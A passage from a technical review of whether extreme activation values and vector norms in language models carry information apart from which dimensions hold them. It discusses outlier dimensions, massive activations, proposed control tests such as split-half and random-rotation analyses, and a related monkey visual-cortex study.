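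Two control runs would clear up much of this. One would score the tail values with the original sum. The other would score the same number of values, drawn at random from the center, with the mean and the minimum rule. If the central values did as well as the tail values, the extremes would have no special role.

### The missing comparison with a classifier that knows the dimensions

Levinson did not compare his results with those of a classifier that is also given the dimension of each value, so it is unclear how much information is lost by ignoring the dimensions. A subject score of 0.3 would suggest a small loss if such a classifier scored 0.35 on the same sentences, but a loss of most of the available information if it scored 0.95.

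He had already used the same sentences in *Beyond Gaussian* to test whether GPT-2 Small's activation vectors point in more similar directions when sentences share a subject or an attribute. An angry tone, all lower case and a childish style stood out most consistently in that analysis, while Japanese, Spanish and upper case stood out in the classification experiment. This could mean that directions and pooled values reflect different properties of a sentence, but the two lists are not strictly comparable because one analysis measured similarity and the other measured prediction.

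Other research suggests that knowing the dimensions helps a lot. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) looks for neurons tied to particular languages inside a model's MLP layers. It measures how often each neuron is active in each language, scales each neuron's frequencies to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, which is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity. For example, a neuron that is active on 40% of Japanese text and 1% of text in every other language would have low entropy. The method removes neurons that are never active enough in any language, then keeps the 1% to 5% with the lowest entropy. These are MLP neurons rather than dimensions of the residual stream, but the method depends on knowing which neurons are active, and Levinson discarded that information.

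In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla (2026) discarded the magnitudes instead, replacing each value with 1 if it was positive and −1 if it was negative. Predicting the next token from these simplified vectors still achieved 72–93% top-5 accuracy in three newer models, Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B. Nalagatla concludes that the sign of a dimension encodes content and its magnitude encodes confidence. If the dimensions were ignored too, each vector would be reduced to a count of its positive values.

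*Bag of Dims* also overlays plots of the residual stream of Qwen 3.5-4B for 20 different prompts. The envelope of the values looks the same for all of them, so the overall range of values seems to depend little on content. Small differences in the tails could still exist, since such a plot would hardly show them.

### Which of the conclusions hold up

The evidence supports the prediction claim reasonably well for these models and sentences. Pooled activation values carry a strong signal about language and upper case, and a weak one about subject matter. In four models, a few tail values were enough to predict text properties, and this result stands even if the comparison with the full vector was unfair.

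Levinson also concluded that the size of extreme values carries a significant amount of information, regardless of which dimension holds them. The experiment can't support the claim that the dimension doesn't matter, since a code tied to a few dimensions could produce the same scores. It also doesn't show that extreme values are more informative than central ones.

### Related tests since January 2025

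The experiment has no known replication, either on the original six models or on any model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later studies addressed different questions and used models from 2023.

*In Machina N400* classified sentences as sensible or nonsensical from the mean of Phi-2's activation values. Its best result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.723, at layer 22 of 32. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random nonsensical sentence above a random sensible one, so guessing would give 0.5. Adding the median, variance, skewness or kurtosis, in any combination, did not reliably improve the result.

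That is mildly discouraging for magnitude coding, since kurtosis might be expected to help if the tails carried extra information. However, the study reduced each sentence to one kurtosis value per layer, which could miss a difference confined to one small side peak. It also rescaled the activations across sentences before computing the statistics. If it did so separately for each dimension, which its description leaves open, the statistics still depended partly on which dimension held each value.

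A hallucination detector scored much higher. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) summarized each layer's activations in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B with statistics that ignore which dimension holds each value, including the norm, the extremes, the share of values near zero and the kurtosis. Using these statistics as its main input, the detector separated correct from false answers in two English datasets with an AUC of about 0.98. An older method, which trains a classifier on the last token's full activation vector at the final layer, scored between 0.80 and 0.89.

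This result doesn't show how well dimension-free statistics work alone, because the detector also used the model's output probabilities, and Alvi and colleagues did not test the activation statistics without them. Much of the detector's performance also depended on its training procedure. Removing one step, which combines several versions of the detector, lowered performance by 9 to 11 percentage points. In one of the two datasets, the correct answers were reference answers and the false ones came from a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, so a detector could do well there partly by recognizing which answers a language model had written.

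## Ruling out a few dimensions that always hold the extremes

Even if a classifier ignores which dimension holds each value, the value alone can identify the dimension. For example, if values near 12 occur only in dimension 300, detecting a 12 is in effect detecting the value of dimension 300. The strongest rival explanation for Levinson's results is therefore an ordinary code tied to a few dimensions.

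### How a fixed code can pass for a magnitude code

Suppose a model has four dimensions and processes two equally common classes of text. Its activation vector is always (8, 0, 0, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 5, 0) for class B. A classifier that gets only the sorted values can always tell the classes apart by checking whether the largest value is 8 or 5.

This code depends entirely on which dimension holds the extreme value. A later layer could read it by subtracting the value in dimension 3 from the value in dimension 1, which gives 8 for class A and −5 for class B. The classifier succeeds only because the two sizes happen to differ. If class B put an 8 in dimension 3 instead, the sorted values would be identical and the classifier would do no better than chance, while the subtraction would work just as well.

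A real magnitude code could produce the same sorted values if the model put the 8 or the 5 in a random dimension for each text. The classifier would again make no mistakes, so its score can't distinguish this free code from the fixed one.

The rival explanation also requires the values in these dimensions to differ between classes. If some dimension held a 20 for every text, the 20 would be equally likely under both classes and would add the same amount to both scores, so the dimension wouldn't help the classifier.

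### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions have extreme values for most inputs. Researchers studied them in BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, citing Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) among those who found that models perform worse without a few extreme dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues (2022) found that these dimensions tended to have larger values for common input tokens, though the link weakened in later layers.

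Conjecture's 2023 survey *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, which Levinson set out to extend, shows two such dimensions among the first 64 in GPT-2 Small, one strongly positive and one strongly negative. Levinson wrote in *Beyond Gaussian* that he saw only small side peaks in these models, not isolated outliers. Both observations may describe the same thing, since a dimension with an unusual mean can create a side peak.

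Macocco and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 words from each of 50,000 passages and recorded the last token's activation vector. They counted a value as extreme if its absolute value was in the top 1% for all dimensions and passages together. If t is the cutoff for that top 1%, dimension j is an outlier dimension when

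|median of the values in dimension j| ≥ t

An outlier dimension is extreme for at least half of the passages. The study's text gives 4 to 36 outlier dimensions per model, but its results list 38 for Qwen-14B. The vectors had 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions, so less than 1% were outliers.

The outlier dimensions supply only part of the tail. Pythia-12b has 5,120 dimensions, so the top 1% contains about 51 values per vector. Each of its 36 outlier dimensions supplies one of those values for at least half of the passages, so together they supply 18 to 36 of the 51 on average, or 35% to 70%. OPT-13B has the same number of dimensions but only four outliers, which supply 4% to 8%. Most of its extreme values must therefore come from dimensions that reach the top 1% in fewer than half of the passages.

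That doesn't make OPT-13B's extremes independent of dimension. For example, a dimension that is extreme only for Japanese text would have an ordinary median in a mixed sample, so it wouldn't count as an outlier dimension, but it would be more useful to a classifier than one that is extreme for everything. In the model Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, few dimensions ever exceeded the outlier threshold, so the extremes came from a small group, whether or not each dimension in it was extreme most of the time.

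### What outlier dimensions do

To test whether the models depend on these dimensions, Macocco and colleagues set the dimensions to 0 in the last layer and measured how often each model still predicted the next token correctly. They also counted how many different tokens each model predicted over the 50,000 passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers set to 0 | Different tokens, intact | Different tokens, outliers set to 0 |
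|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

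Setting the same number of random dimensions to 0 never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied, which suggests that these dimensions normally favor a small set of tokens. In support of this, when Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions of Pythia-12b, it predicted just 195 different tokens. It chose "the" 15,272 times and was still right 4.7% of the time.

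A model scores each candidate token with a weighted sum of the last layer's values, so the team could calculate how much the outlier dimensions contributed to each score. In Pythia-12b, these dimensions raised the score of "the" by about the same amount whether the model predicted "the" or "States". When a rarer token was appropriate, the other dimensions had to outweigh this increase.

The other three models did not follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions added almost nothing to the token scores, so removing them changed little. StableLM-12B lost much of its accuracy without them, but its predictions became less varied. BERT had also behaved differently. Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicted common tokens more often after they removed its extreme dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and how the dimensions were chosen could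 explain the conflict.

In the five models that fit the pattern, the extreme values have a known use that depends on which dimensions hold them and has more to do with word frequency than with subject or style. But the values are not perfectly constant, and in some outlier dimensions they vary with the frequency of the token the model predicts. All-uppercase text might lead a model to predict rarer tokens, which would shift these values. That could help explain why Levinson's classifier recognized upper case, but nobody has checked this in GPT-2 or the smaller Pythia models.

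Training records suggest that dimensions can become extreme before a model depends on them. Pythia-12b had one outlier dimension after 500 training steps and 38 after 4,000. Removing those 38 lowered accuracy only from 31.1% to 30.7%. By step 64,000 it had 21, and removing them lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 35.7%.

### Massive activations

Massive activations also occur in a few fixed dimensions, but they are a separate phenomenon from the outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues studied. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports them in a wide range of models. The table compares the two phenomena.

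| | Outlier dimensions | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Most tokens | The first token and, in some models, punctuation or words such as "and" |
| Size | About 9 to 29 standard deviations above the average absolute value | Above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median |
| Number | 4 to 38 dimensions in the last layer | Often four or fewer values in a whole text |
| Layers | Most common in the last layer of most models | From an early layer until shortly before the end |

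In LLaMA2-7B, for example, massive activations appear only in dimensions 1415 and 2533. They occur at the first token and at the first period or line break, so a text has at most four. The values in both dimensions suddenly become extreme at layer 2 and stay that way until layer 30. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token.

Sun and colleagues also checked LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B for dimensions whose values exceeded 6 across many layers, tokens and texts. They found 10 such dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none held a massive activation.

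The sizes of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to 0 at one layer cut the model's average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, but it does not seem to depend on the small differences between texts.

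Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as constants. Attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. Massive activations attract attention to the tokens that hold them, and those tokens then add nearly the same amount to every token's vector. When the team trained a GPT-2 model with extra learned terms that could supply this constant directly, massive activations disappeared and the model performed equally well.

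*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on a wider range of models and found that the importance of massive activations varies between them. In LLaMA-2-7B, setting massive activations to 0 raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, perplexity changed by less than 1%. The extra attention terms removed massive activations from GPT-2 but not from a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and both models did worse on other tasks.

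Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models. In those models, a massive activation could indicate something about a text's wording. But the extreme values were still few in number and confined to a small set of fixed dimensions.

Massive activations could also have affected Levinson's results in another way if he averaged the activation vectors over each sentence. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that values near the end of GPT-2 can reach 3,000. If a value of 3,000 at the first token were the only large value in its dimension, the average would be about 300 for a ten-token sentence and 100 for a thirty-token sentence. A classifier that ignores dimensions would then be detecting sentence length, because the first-token value would be the same in every sentence and only the number of tokens would change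 the average.

### Why the two small Pythia models may have failed

Levinson's tail-only classifier failed on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m but worked on Pythia-1b. A possible clue comes from *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the ratio of the largest activation value to the median in nine Pythia models during training. By the end of training, the ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in Pythia-12b. It rose steeply with model size up to 1 billion parameters, leveled off, then rose again beyond 6 billion.

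The smallest models fall short of the usual definition of a massive activation, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues argue that these models' largest values follow the same pattern. The extremes also depended on depth. In middle layers the ratio usually grew until the end of training, while in the first few and last one or two layers it usually peaked early and then fell.

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) reports similar results for small Pythia models. The largest residual stream values were much greater in a 125-million-parameter model than in a smaller one. The first few blocks and the final layer had few outliers.

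These findings fit the guess that the two smaller models had too few tail values at many layers, but they don't test it. Levinson's classifier needed more than three values in the side peaks at each layer, whereas the ratio describes only the largest value. A model could have one enormous value and no side peaks, or many moderate side-peak values but no enormous one. Massive activations also hardly vary with the text, so larger ones would not help the classifier much.

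### Language-specific dimensions

Japanese and Spanish were among the easiest attributes for Levinson's classifier. Dimensions whose values depend on a text's language could explain this, and *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) found evidence for them in Llama2, Llama 3.1 and Aya23 models. For each of five languages, the study averaged activation vectors over 50 sentences. It then compared this average with the average for the same sentences in English, or for the same text at an earlier layer, and picked the 400 dimensions that differed most, which is about 10% of the dimensions in Llama2-7B.

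To test whether these dimensions affect the output, the researchers asked the models to translate English sentences without naming a target language. As the models ran, the researchers overwrote the chosen dimensions with scaled averages for one language. This often switched the output to that language while keeping much of the meaning. They scored the results by multiplying the rate of successful switches by a measure of translation quality. In one comparison on Llama2-7B, changing 400 dimensions scored 15.80 and changing only the top 50 scored 13.62, so a small group of dimensions produced most of the effect.

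Japanese and Spanish share 98 of their 400 dimensions in Llama2-7B, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Japanese and Chinese share 193. So each language has many dimensions that the others don't use in the same way, and a Japanese text could produce extreme values where an English text does not. Levinson's classifier could detect that difference without access to the dimensions.

However, the study did not include GPT-2 or Pythia. It focused on the transition from the middle layers to the last one, and found larger language-specific values in later layers. But Levinson's side peaks for Japanese were clearest in early layers, so different dimensions might produce them. The method also picks 400 dimensions regardless of how widely the model spreads language information, although a plot for Llama2-13B shows a few dimensions that stand out sharply from the rest.

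*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) instead treats the language of a text as a direction, or a small set of directions, in activation space. The two descriptions are compatible, because a direction can have a few large entries and many small ones. Its effect on the histogram depends on how concentrated it is in a few dimensions.

Suppose 768 dimensions each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Japanese text adds a vector of length 20. If four dimensions share this shift equally, each moves by 10 and creates a clear side peak. If all 768 share it equally, each moves by only 0.72, which is too little to create a side peak. But if half move up and half move down, the pooled standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.23. A single sentence has 768 values at each layer, enough to measure the standard deviation to within about 0.03, so a classifier could easily detect the change. A high score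 for Japanese could therefore come from four special dimensions or from a small shift in all 768, and both are ordinary linear codes.

### Tests that use the dimension labels

Levinson's January 2025 post, *Activation magnitudes matter on their own*, does not report which dimensions held the tail values, or any test designed to rule out that the same few dimensions always held them. Anyone with the activation vectors could run several such tests without retraining the models.

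Shuffling the values within each vector can't show whether the extremes always fall in the same few dimensions, because a classifier that ignores dimensions gets the same scores before and after the shuffle either way.

Other tests do separate the two codes. The table gives the accuracy each would produce in the four-dimensional example, where guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Fixed code | Free code |
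|---|---|---|
| Classify from the sorted values | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle each vector, then classify from the sorted values | 100% | 100% |
| Classify only from which dimension holds the extreme value | 100% | 50% |
| Standardize each dimension, then classify from the sorted values | 50% | 100% |
| Remove dimensions 1 and 3, then classify from the sorted values | 50% | 75% |
| Estimate densities on two random dimensions and classify with the other two | 50% | 75% |

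The simplest first check is to record which dimension holds each tail value. If GPT-2 Small has 40 tail values per vector, spread evenly over its 768 dimensions, each dimension will hold a tail value in about one of every 19 vectors. A dimension that holds one in nearly every vector will stand out. The counts should be separate for each class, because pooled counts can hide a dimension that is extreme for only one of them. If a dimension is extreme only for Japanese, one of twelve attributes, it holds a tail value in every Japanese sentence but in only one vector out of twelve overall, which is not far from the even rate.

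A researcher could then train one classifier on the list of dimensions that hold tail values, without their sizes, and another on the sizes without the dimensions. If only the sizes predicted the class, that would strongly support magnitude coding. If the dimensions alone did as well as the sizes, a fixed code could explain Levinson's scores. A third classifier trained on both might do better than either, but this would not show that the model uses a magnitude code, because in a linear representation a feature's strength also affects the size of the value in each dimension.

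Standardizing means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated over all classes. In the fixed code, dimension 1 holds 8 for half of the texts and 0 for the rest, so its mean and standard deviation are both 4. The 8 becomes 1 and the 0 becomes −1. In dimension 3, the 5 also becomes 1 and the 0 becomes −1. Class A vectors become (1, 0, −1, 0) and class B vectors become (−1, 0, 1, 0), which have the same sorted values. In the free code, every dimension has the same mean and standard deviation, so the 8 stays larger than the 5.

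Standardizing works less well for a dimension that is extreme for only one of many attributes. Suppose a dimension holds 12 for Japanese and 0 for the other eleven attributes. After standardizing, the 12 becomes about 3.3 and the zeros become −0.3, so Japanese still has an extreme value. If Spanish has a similar dimension of its own, the classifier will confuse Japanese with Spanish but can still separate both from English. Good scores after standardizing would therefore rule out dimensions that are extreme for everything, but not language-specific ones.

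Removing dimensions can deal with both outlier dimensions and language-specific ones. The researcher would remove them only from the classifier's input, whereas Macocco and colleagues changed the model itself. The outlier dimensions have to be found separately at each layer, because most of those in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. To catch language-specific dimensions as well, the researcher could use the training sentences to rank dimensions by how much their values differ between classes, then remove the top 5, 10, 20 and so on. If a few dimensions hold the signal, the score on the test sentences will fall much faster than when the researcher removes the same number at random. If the signal doesn't depend on which dimensions hold it, the scores should fall at the same rate.

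The split-half test is the most direct, but it is only a proposal, as no published study appears to have tried it on this problem. The researcher would randomly divide the dimensions into two halves, estimate each class's densities from the training vectors using one half, and classify test sentences using only the other. A magnitude code should carry over to the other half because an 8 means the same thing in every dimension, whereas a code tied to a few dimensions should not.

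In the fixed example, suppose dimension 1 falls in the half used to estimate the densities and dimension 3 falls in the test half. The densities will link an 8 with class A, but the test half never contains an 8. Zeros are less common in class A's density because some of its values were 8, so the classifier labels every text B and is right half the time. The other splits also give 50%. In the free example, the extreme value lands in the test half for half of the texts. The classifier gets those right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%.

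With real models, the researcher would repeat this over many random splits and average the scores. They would compare that average with the score of a classifier whose densities come from the same half of the dimensions it uses on the test sentences, since halving the number of values could lower the score by itself. If the two scores were close, a few fixed dimensions could not explain Levinson's result.

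A linear code spread over many dimensions would also pass the split-half test. If Japanese text shifts all 768 dimensions by 0.72, 384 up and 384 down, the distribution of values will widen in both halves of the split. The same would happen if Japanese text produced longer activation vectors, with every value 20% further from 0.

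## Separating extreme values from vector length and text statistics

Extreme values may show only that the whole activation vector is long. Multiplying a vector by 1.2 moves every value 20% further from 0, so more values land in the tails of the histogram, whichever dimensions they are in. In that case, the histogram would give no information beyond the vector's norm. More simply, the tails and the norm may both reflect surface facts about the text, such as the number of tokens in a sentence.

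### How a longer vector fills the tails

Suppose the 768 values of a GPT-2 Small vector follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and any value more than 3 from the center counts as a tail value. The average vector has about 2 tail values. If every value grows by 20%, the average rises to between 9 and 10. Under a logistic distribution, it rises from about 7 to 16. A modest difference in vector length therefore becomes a large difference in tail counts for a classifier that uses only the tails.

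This could have affected Levinson's tail-only run in *Activation magnitudes matter on their own*, which gave the minimum score to any layer with three or fewer tail values. A small change in length could have moved a layer above or below that cutoff.

One way to measure how spiky a vector is, whatever its length, is the ratio of its largest absolute value to its root mean square. *TWLA* (2026), a method for compressing language models, writes this as

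κ(x) = √m × (largest absolute value in x) / (norm of x)

where m is the number of dimensions. The vectors (9, 0, 1, 0) and (8, 3, 3, 0) both have norm √82, but κ is 1.99 for the first and 1.77 for the second. Doubling either vector doubles both its largest value and its norm, so κ stays the same.

The most direct control is to run the classification twice more, once using only the norms (one per layer) and once using all the values after dividing each vector by its norm. If the norms alone do as well as the original values, the irreducibility claim fails. If the rescaled values still do well, the shape of the histogram matters as well as its width.

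Outlier dimensions complicate the second run. Suppose one dimension holds 40 and the other 767 hold 1 or −1. The norm is then about 48.7. If the 40 becomes 60, the norm rises to 66.1, and dividing by it leaves the other 767 values 26% smaller than before. The classifier's input would differ in every dimension, although only one had changed before the division. Removing the outlier dimensions before computing the norm avoids this.

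### What a random rotation does to the values

A random rotation approaches the problem from the other side. It preserves each vector's norm and scrambles almost everything else about its values.

Start with a vector of length 1 and multiply it by a random orthogonal matrix, which can turn or reflect a vector but can't change its length. As *3DTurboQuant* (2026) notes, the result is equally likely to be any point on the unit sphere, whatever the original direction was. *TurboQuant* (2025), which uses random rotations to compress vectors, proves a lemma about the entries of such a point. In d dimensions, the density of a single entry t is

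f(t) = Γ(d/2) / [√π × Γ((d − 1)/2)] × (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2)

The part with the gamma functions is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The rest of the formula comes from geometry. When one entry equals t, the others must lie on a sphere of radius √(1 − t²), which shrinks as t approaches 1 or −1.

When d is large, (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2) is almost the same as e^(−dt²/2), which is a bell curve with variance 1/d. For d = 768 and t = 0.1, the two expressions give 0.0214 and 0.0215. The variance is 1/d because the squares of the entries add up to 1 and the rotation gives every entry the same distribution. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) plots the histogram for several sizes. It is U-shaped with 2 dimensions, bell-shaped with 8, and indistinguishable from a bell curve with 1,024.

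A vector with norm r has entries r times as large, so after rotation

each entry is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance r²/d.

The entries also become almost independent. Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1987 that any fixed number of entries from a random point on a sphere of radius √d behave like independent draws from a standard bell curve, with an error that shrinks like 1/d (restated in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, 2026). The histogram of a single rotated vector is therefore close to a bell curve centered at 0, whose only adjustable number is its width, which gives the norm.

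Three invented vectors with 768 dimensions show the consequence.

| Nonzero entries | Largest value | Norm | Standard deviation of the values after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 10s | 10 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Sixteen 5s | 5 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Four 20s | 20 | 40 | 1.44 |

Before rotation, a classifier that ignores which dimension holds each value can tell all three apart. After rotation, it can still recognize the third by its norm, but it can't tell the first two apart.

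Rotation flattens real activations in much the same way. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rotated the inputs to the linear layers of several models to store the values in four bits. The ratio κ ranged from 7 to 47 without rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation. A sample of 2,000 to 10,000 values from a bell curve would give about 3.6 to 4.0.

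The rotation has to mix all the dimensions. Some software saves computation by rotating a vector in separate blocks, but this can leave outliers behind. In their work, rotating one 9,728-value input of Qwen3-4B in 19 blocks of 512 left κ at 7.0. In a test of magnitude coding, the classifier could succeed by using such outliers, making the norm look responsible. Under simplifying assumptions, *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) derives that full mixing divides excess kurtosis by the number of dimensions, so a value of 100 would fall to 0.13 in a 768-dimensional model.

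### Why one rotation is not enough

To run the test, a researcher would rotate every activation vector at a layer, estimate the densities again from the rotated training vectors, and classify the test sentences from their rotated vectors. If the scores stay as high as before, the norm is probably enough to explain them, but if they fall to chance, the signal depended on the original dimensions.

A fall to chance after rotation would not establish magnitude coding. Rotation spreads a value of 12 in dimension 300 over all the dimensions, so it destroys a code tied to dimension 300 just as thoroughly as one that doesn't depend on which dimension holds the value. The split-half test is still needed to distinguish the two.

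The rotation test is most useful where the split-half test fails to rule out a linear code. Suppose again that 768 values have standard deviation 1 and that Japanese text adds a vector of length 20, spread evenly over all the dimensions. This linear code passes the split-half test. It also raises the typical norm from 27.7 to 34.2, because the squared norm grows from 768 to about 1,168. The classifier would still succeed after rotation, and the researcher would know that a difference in norm could explain its success.

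However, using the same rotation for every vector can still leak an ordinary linear feature to the classifier. The sum of a rotated vector's entries does not depend on their order, so the classifier can use it. This sum is also a weighted sum of the original entries, with weights set by the rotation. It therefore measures the original vector along one arbitrary direction, which can by chance pick up a linear feature.

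In the Japanese example, the two classes typically end up about 0.72 standard deviations apart along that direction. This would allow 64% accuracy at a single layer if the classes were equally common. About one rotation in 20 would give at least twice that separation, enough for 76% accuracy. A researcher who tried only one rotation could mistake the separation for a signal in the norm.

Repeating the test with about 20 rotations would show how much the scores depend on the choice of rotation. Averaging the scores wouldn't remove the leak, because a classifier trained after the rotation can use the separation between classes in whatever direction the rotation gives it. Drawing a new random rotation for every vector does remove the leak, because each vector then points in a random direction and only the norms can differ between classes. The difference between the scores with shared rotations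 and with per-vector rotations measures the leak.

Nobody appears to have run either version on Levinson's classifier. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a rotation removes the heavy tails from the residual stream, but they did not classify text before and after the rotation.

### What the norm reflects

If Levinson's scores did survive rotation, the next question would be why some texts have longer vectors. Research on norms gives several possible answers.

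The oldest concerns word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied embeddings from skip-gram with negative sampling, a method that learns a word's vector from the words around it. They found that the squared norm reflects how much a word reveals about its neighbors. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

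KL = Σ p(c | w) × log[p(c | w) / p(c)]

where p(c | w) is the share of word c among the neighbors of word w, and p(c) is its share in the whole text.

Suppose a language has only two context words, each making up half of the text. A word whose neighbors are split 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.02, while one whose neighbors are split 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.37. The second word should have the longer vector.

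Word frequency can distort this relationship because a rare word has few neighbors, and their mix can look unusual by chance. Oyama and colleagues therefore removed spurious correlations due to frequency in their experiments, and the result held. Their theory also covers the context-dependent vectors of language models, which suggests that text full of specialized terms could produce longer vectors than everyday text.

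The norm also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5% per layer over much of the network and is almost five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5. In some Pythia models, the norm falls again in later layers. Levinson estimated separate densities for each layer, so differences in norm between layers can't explain his scores, but any analysis that pools layers would mix short vectors with long ones.

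Norms also depend on the token. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* measured how much norms vary three-quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, averaged over ten text collections.

| Model | Generated tokens | Last token of the prompt | All tokens of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
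| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 7.2% | 478.8% |

The last column is high because it pools tokens with very different norms, including the first token, whose norm stands out in the Llama and Qwen models. For the last token alone, a 20% difference between two classes would be clear in Llama or Qwen but hard to see in Gemma.

That study's norm-only classifiers stayed near chance even in Gemma, where norms vary most. They were trying to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, all differences of meaning between English texts. A language or writing system might still affect the norm, so the result is stronger evidence about Levinson's subjects and tones than about Japanese.

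Vector length mattered more for fluency. The study turned activation vectors strongly toward a concept, then compared keeping their original length with making them 20% longer. Lengthening them reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 but hardly changed the effect on the concept.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* connects the norm with reasoning. In Qwen3 models, norms stay fairly low through the early and middle layers and rise sharply in the last quarter. They are also higher when the model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly.

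The study identified reasoning features using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break an activation vector into many features, with only a few active at once. In four models, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of these features. The norm's correlation with the model's uncertainty about the next token was 0.52 to 0.67, measured only in the last quarter of layers.

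The first correlation covers all layers, and both quantities rise toward the end of the network, so much of the correlation could come from this shared growth. The second mostly avoids this problem and is noticeably weaker.

The study also shrank high-norm vectors in the last quarter of layers to a tenth of their length. This harmed the model's reasoning much more than shrinking the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. But the high-norm tokens included words such as "if" and "but", which help to organize an argument, so damaging their vectors could hurt its reasoning whether or not the model uses vector length as a signal.

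Another of its experiments generated several answers to a question and chose the one with the highest total norm, summed over the answer's tokens and the model's middle and late layers. This total confounds the norm with text length, because a longer answer gets a higher total even if each of its vectors has an ordinary length.

### A magnitude code in the visual cortex

The clearest example of information in the overall magnitude of a neural population's response comes from monkeys. In *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability*, Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues (2019) studied a brain region that helps to recognize objects. Most accounts hold that an object's identity lies in the pattern of activity across neurons, or the direction of the response vector, and many analyses rescale all the vectors to the same length. Jaegle and colleagues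 asked whether the length might reflect how easy an image is to remember.

Two rhesus monkeys viewed each photograph for 400 milliseconds and reported with an eye movement whether it was new or familiar. No image appeared more than twice. The researchers estimated each image's memorability with MemNet, a neural network trained on people's results in an online memory game. Images with higher scores were also easier for the monkeys to remember.

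The electrodes recorded only about 26 neurons per session, too few to estimate the length of the population's response. The team therefore combined 27 sessions into one artificial population of 707 neurons, with responses to 107 images. For each image, they counted each neuron's spikes over 80 milliseconds and took the norm of the counts.

The norm correlated with memorability at 0.68, so it accounted for about 46% of the variation. Without images of faces or bodies, the correlation was 0.62. It was also 0.62 when the images were new and 0.58 when the monkeys saw them again.

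This link can arise without training for memory, as a by-product of learning another task. In a network trained only to classify objects and scenes, response norms for 10,000 images also correlated with the images' memorability. The correlation was stronger than in an untrained copy at every layer, and it generally increased with depth. Two other image networks showed the same pattern.

The artificial population combines sessions that used different images, because the monkeys never saw an image more than twice. Each of the 107 "images" is therefore a group of images with similar memorability scores, matched across sessions. This averages out much of what is particular to each picture, so the correlation for a single image might be lower. The study also relied on earlier work for its assumption that the direction of the response vector encodes an image's identity.

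The result supports a code based on the whole vector's length (its norm) more than one based on its extreme values. The correlation stayed strong when the team excluded the neurons that fired most, and it was also strong when they replaced the norm with the average firing rate. Firing rates can't be negative, so the average and the norm tend to rise together. Residual stream values can be negative, so a vector there can have a large norm and a low average. For example, (3, −3) has an average of 0 and a norm of about 4.2.

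### When two signals share one magnitude

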